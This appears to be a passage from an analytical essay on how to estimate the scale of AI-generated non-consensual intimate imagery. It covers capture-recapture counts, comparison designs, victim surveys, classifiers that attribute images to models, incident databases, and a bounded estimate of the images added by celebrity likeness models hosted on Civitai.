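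*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses the method to count infections and gives four conditions for it. The population must be clearly defined, analysts must be able to match cases reliably, the lists must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. The last three conditions can fail to hold for abuse images.

Hotlines are not independent, because they share hashes of known images. If A sends its hashes to B, and B's scans then find 300 more of A's images, B has 1,300 images and the overlap is 500. The estimate falls to 5,200, although the number of images has not changed. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes the same problem in medicine, where the hospital doctors who enter a diagnosis in one database are often responsible for notifying the others.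 If hotlines recorded how they found each image, analysts could exclude matches that came from shared hashes and avoid much of the error.

Other failures raise the estimate. If B avoids sites that A already covers and the overlap drops to 50, the estimate is 40,000. Missed matches also raise it. Cropping an image can change its hash, and analysts who miss half of the true matches will double their estimate.

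The most serious problem is that hotlines have no chance of finding some images. Suppose that only 2,000 of the 10,000 images are posted where hotlines look. If A finds 1,000 of these, B finds 800 and both find 400 of the same images, the formula gives 2,000, which is right for the posted images but misses four fifths of the total. No reanalysis can recover images that never leave a private computer. A milder version of this error affected early estimates of the size of the web. According to *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026), researchers in 1998 used the overlap between search engines, and a 2004 reanalysis gave a figure about 2.5 times as high after allowing for some pages being easier to find than others.

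A third list helps, since two lists give no way to test independence. The UK's Home Office used several lists to estimate the number of potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation for the Quantification of Modern Slavery* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) reproduces the data, which cover 2,744 people, only 221 of whom were on more than one list. The Home Office estimated that there were 10,000 to 13,000 victims, which implies that roughly three quarters were on no list. Critics have disputed such estimates for nearly two centuries. Binette and Steorts explain that more data cannot settle the dispute, because every estimate needs an assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones, and the lists contain no information that could test it.

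Lists of identified victims are short, which raises a further difficulty. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019) reports that studies of human trafficking normally include some pairs of lists with no overlap, which would mean dividing by zero. Statisticians can add 1 to the length of each list and to the overlap, then subtract 1 from the result. With lists of 50 and 40 victims, a single match then halves the estimate from 2,090 to about 1,045.

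### Exposed and unexposed groups

The second step needs a comparison. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that a release affected with the change in a group that it did not:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Synthetic control weights several comparison groups so that their combined record matches the affected group's record before the release. Difference-in-differences uses an existing comparison group as it is, and assumes that both it and the affected group would have changed by the same amount without the release.

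That assumption is easier to defend with several releases, especially if the groups can swap roles. A new image generator makes fake images the exposed group and fake videos the comparison group, while a new video generator does the reverse. In an invented example, each release adds 80 posts a week to a forum. Without any release, image posts would have grown by 100 and video posts by 160.

| Release | Change in exposed group | Change in comparison group | Estimated effect |
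|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | Images, +180 | Videos, +160 | +20 |
| Video generator | Videos, +240 | Images, +100 | +140 |

Both estimates are wrong because videos were growing faster anyway, but the errors cancel, so the average is the correct 80. The design would still fail if people switched from images to videos. When 30 image posts become video posts, the exposed group gains 30 and the comparison group loses 30, so the estimate rises by 60 even though nobody posted more.

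Comparing countries would avoid that problem, and it is often possible for a hosted service that launches in one country at a time. But open weights become available in every country with an internet connection on the same day. Some groups are still less exposed than others, such as people without a powerful graphics card or speakers of a language the model handles badly. Comparing them with more exposed groups measures only the difference in effect. If a release increases abuse by 30 percent in the more exposed group and 10 percent in the less exposed group, the comparison gives 20 percentage points and misses the 10 percent increase that both groups shared.

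The subforum comparisons by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro partly avoid this problem, because they don't need a country that the events had not reached.

### Asking victims and searching for them

Surveys do not depend on what platforms report. A study led by Australia's RMIT University surveyed more than 7,200 adults in Australia, the UK and the US, and 7 percent said they had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse since turning 18 (Xinhua, *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse*, 2026). The definition covers making intimate images with AI without consent, sharing them and threatening to release them.

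Men reported this abuse more often than women, at 10.2 percent compared with 3.8 percent, which is surprising because 96 percent of the likeness models that Hawkins and colleagues labeled by hand depict women. The samples are too large for chance to explain the gap between men and women. However, the survey and the model count cover different things. Public likeness models mostly depict celebrities, while the survey reached the general population and counted threats, which may not require a finished image. Both figures could be right if men receive more threats, but Xinhua's account does not separate threats from images.

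Careless answers could also account for some of the reported abuse. When an experience is rare, a few mistaken answers make a large difference. If 3 percent of the people who had experienced nothing ticked "yes," the true rate would be about 4 percent instead of the reported 7. An earlier survey also found higher rates among men, which makes a chance result less likely, though both surveys could contain the same kind of error.

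That earlier survey, by Flynn and colleagues (2022), found that 14.1 percent of respondents had experienced abuse, according to *Behind the Deepfake* (2024). The drop to 7 percent is not evidence that abuse declined, because Flynn and colleagues included any digitally altered image. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) warns against comparing surveys because they differ in what they count and in the periods they cover.

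The period a survey question covers matters most for measuring the effect of a model release. A question about everything since age 18 combines many years, so the answer would hardly change in the year after a release. UNICEF reports on a survey that asked about the past year, in which at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes. Repeating that question every year would show a trend, but few victims could say which model made an image.

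Searching for a fixed list of people can find some of the images that victims don't know about. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, checked 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and found 138 women and nine men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, or one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. The RMIT survey found the opposite pattern. Politicians are more visible than most people, so neither of Shultz's rates applies to the general population.

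The phrase "associated with" is broad. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the 720 members of the European Parliament, counted 50 people, but manipulated images of only eight were online. For 22 members, the searches found pages with a link to a nudify app next to the person's biography or portrait. Such a page invites abuse, but it does not show that anyone made an image. The number of victims is therefore eight or 50, depending on the definition.

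Running the same search before and after a release would give a series that no platform's reporting policy could distort. But the series would be slow to show improvements. More than a month after the authorities seized one site, Shultz still found 47 of its records through Google.

### Which model made an image

If investigators could tell which fine-tune made each image, they could count each fine-tune's images directly. Image generators leave faint traces in their output, and researchers train classifiers to recognize them. Dayal, Garg and Sen (2026), in *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion*, tested whether these traces can distinguish versions of one base model. Their system chose correctly among ten versions of SDXL 99.03 percent of the time on the kinds of prompts it had trained on, and 88.55 percent on unfamiliar kinds. For one version, accuracy on unfamiliar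 kinds was only 70.5 percent.

The system chose from ten options that always included the right answer, whereas an investigator would have to consider the hundreds of thousands of models on public hubs. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) reported 98.9 percent accuracy with 25 generators and 95.0 percent with 27, and also tested images whose true source was not on the list. The classifier could often flag these images as coming from an unknown generator. It did worst with unknown fine-tunes, which it assigned with high confidence to a related model on the list.

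This error could greatly inflate a count. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 images on a forum came from a certain fine-tune, and a classifier recognizes 885 of them. Another 6,000 came from other models on its list, and it wrongly assigns 2 percent of these, or 120, to the fine-tune. The count is then 1,005, close to the true 1,000. But if the last 3,000 came from a sibling model that is not on the list, and the classifier assigns half of them to the fine-tune, the count rises to 2,505. This can happen even if the classifier is highly accurate in a closed test, where every image comes from a model on its list.

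Images on forums have also often been compressed and cropped several times. Livne and colleagues trained a version of their system to handle damaged images, but each training image had only one kind of damage. Current forensic methods are therefore much better suited to estimating which family of base models a large set of images came from than to tracing a particular image to a particular fine-tune.

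Another method could help estimate how many nudify apps run on open weights, which is still unknown. In *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models*, Cheung, Dantam and colleagues (2026) test a service by generating many images from one prompt and comparing their statistical properties with those of images from a known base model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 1.000 at telling the base model from its LoRAs and 0.855 at telling the whole family from unrelated models. The test covered only five LoRAs and five unrelated models. Cheung and colleagues also assume the operator has not tried to evade detection, and an auditor would have to adapt the method for apps that accept a photograph instead of a prompt.

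### Incident databases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most evidence on harm from fake content comes from incident databases. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit mostly news articles, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to sort news coverage. When Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) wrote *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards that had not yet caused harm. 123 named contributors had supplied 84 percent of the submissions to the AI Incident Database.

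Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize AI's role, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition. If half the cases pass each stage, about 16 in 1,000 reach the database. If publicity raises the pass rate at two of the stages from 50 to 75 percent, the number of entries more than doubles even though the amount of harm hasn't changed.

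Repeated coverage can inflate the count further. The OECD monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so it may count a later article about the same event as a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases in which chatbots had contributed to self-harm in the US, and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

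They conclude that sexual deepfakes are now too common for incident counts to be useful, and that researchers need surveys and platform data. This seems right, because a newspaper may cover the first deepfake case at a local school but not later ones.

Adding other sources doesn't necessarily produce a total. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) combines the AI Incident Database with FBI complaints, IWF data, victim surveys and news reports, but claims to show only the direction and approximate size of each kind of harm. Even these estimates depend on what each source measures. Raza uses the rise in AI-generated videos recorded by the IWF as evidence of abuse by peers such as classmates, but the IWF's totals do not show who made the videos.

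### A bounded estimate for likeness models

The "Celebrity" models on Civitai offer a starting point for a numerical estimate, because Hawkins and colleagues recorded their downloads. The uplift from hosting these models is

added NCII images = downloads × share used for NCII × images per use × share that would not otherwise exist

Here a "use" means one download that someone used for NCII. The counterfactual is a world in which the base models were public but Civitai hosted no likeness models. Only the number of downloads comes from data.

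| Quantity | Low | Middle | High | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads by the end of 2024 | 14.9 million | 14.9 million | 14.9 million | Observed |
| Share used for NCII | 2% | 10% | 50% | Assumption |
| NCII images per use | 1 | 20 | 400 | Assumption |
| Share that would not otherwise exist | 5% | 20% | 80% | Assumption |

The middle values give about 6 million added images. Using every low value gives 15,000, and using every high value gives 2.4 billion.

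All three assumptions are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at once. Mengesha and colleagues suggest giving each quantity an uncertainty factor u, so that the true value probably lies between the middle value divided by u and the middle value multiplied by u. The factors here are 5, 20 and 4. If the errors are independent and each quantity follows a lognormal distribution, which suits positive numbers that can vary many times over, the combined factor is

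u = exp(√[(ln 5)² + (ln 20)² + (ln 4)²]) ≈ 39

The 95 percent range is then about 150,000 to 230 million images. Changing one assumption at a time shows where this uncertainty comes from.

| Assumption varied | Added images | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|
| Share used for NCII | 1.2 million to 30 million | 25 |
| NCII images per use | 300,000 to 119 million | 400 |
| Share that would not otherwise exist | 1.5 million to 24 million | 16 |

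The number of images per use adds the most uncertainty to the combined estimate. If researchers knew it exactly, the high end of the range would be about 70 times the low end, compared with about 1,500 times now. Knowing either of the other two quantities exactly would still leave a ratio of more than 700. Different assumptions would change these numbers, but images per use would probably remain the largest source of uncertainty, because the other two quantities are shares that cannot exceed 100 percent, while one person can make thousands of images.

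Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts' plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. The range here spans more than three, so the 6 million figure is too uncertain to quote as a finding. The calculation is still useful for deciding what to measure next.

Measuring images per use would require a large sample, because a few heavy users may produce most of the images. Suppose that 99 percent of users make five images each and 1 percent make 2,000. The average is about 25, but a random sample of 50 users has a 60 percent chance of including no heavy user, in which case the estimate would be five. Seized computers could supply image counts for offenders, who are not typical users. Logs from Civitai's own image generator might show how many images people made with each model, though the site's ban on sexual images of real people would have kept much of the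 abuse off that generator.

### Images, victims and offenders

The unit of measurement can reverse a comparison between two releases. Suppose one release leads a single user to make 10,000 images of one woman, and another leads 1,000 teenagers to make one image each of a different classmate. The first adds ten times as many images, but the second adds 1,000 times as many victims and offenders.

For Civitai's likeness models, the number of victims is much less uncertain than the number of images. Nearly every model depicts one person, so the 34,439 models cannot have produced images of many more than 34,439 people, however many images each user made. The number of victims is probably far lower, because popular actresses have several models each, and an extra model of the same actress can add images and offenders but not victims.

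The number of offenders is harder to estimate, because the download total does not show how many people were downloading. Surveys could provide a separate figure. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* describes a survey of 7,231 people in Australia, the UK and the US about making, sharing or threatening to share such images. Some offenders will deny their actions even in an anonymous survey.

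These differences also determine which record could show a change. Australia, the UK and the US have roughly 340 million adults, so a rate of 7 percent means about 24 million victims. Even if every "Celebrity" model on Civitai depicted a different adult in those countries, the people depicted would make up about one in 700 of those victims. Deleting all the models could prevent millions of images without noticeably changing the result of a victim survey.
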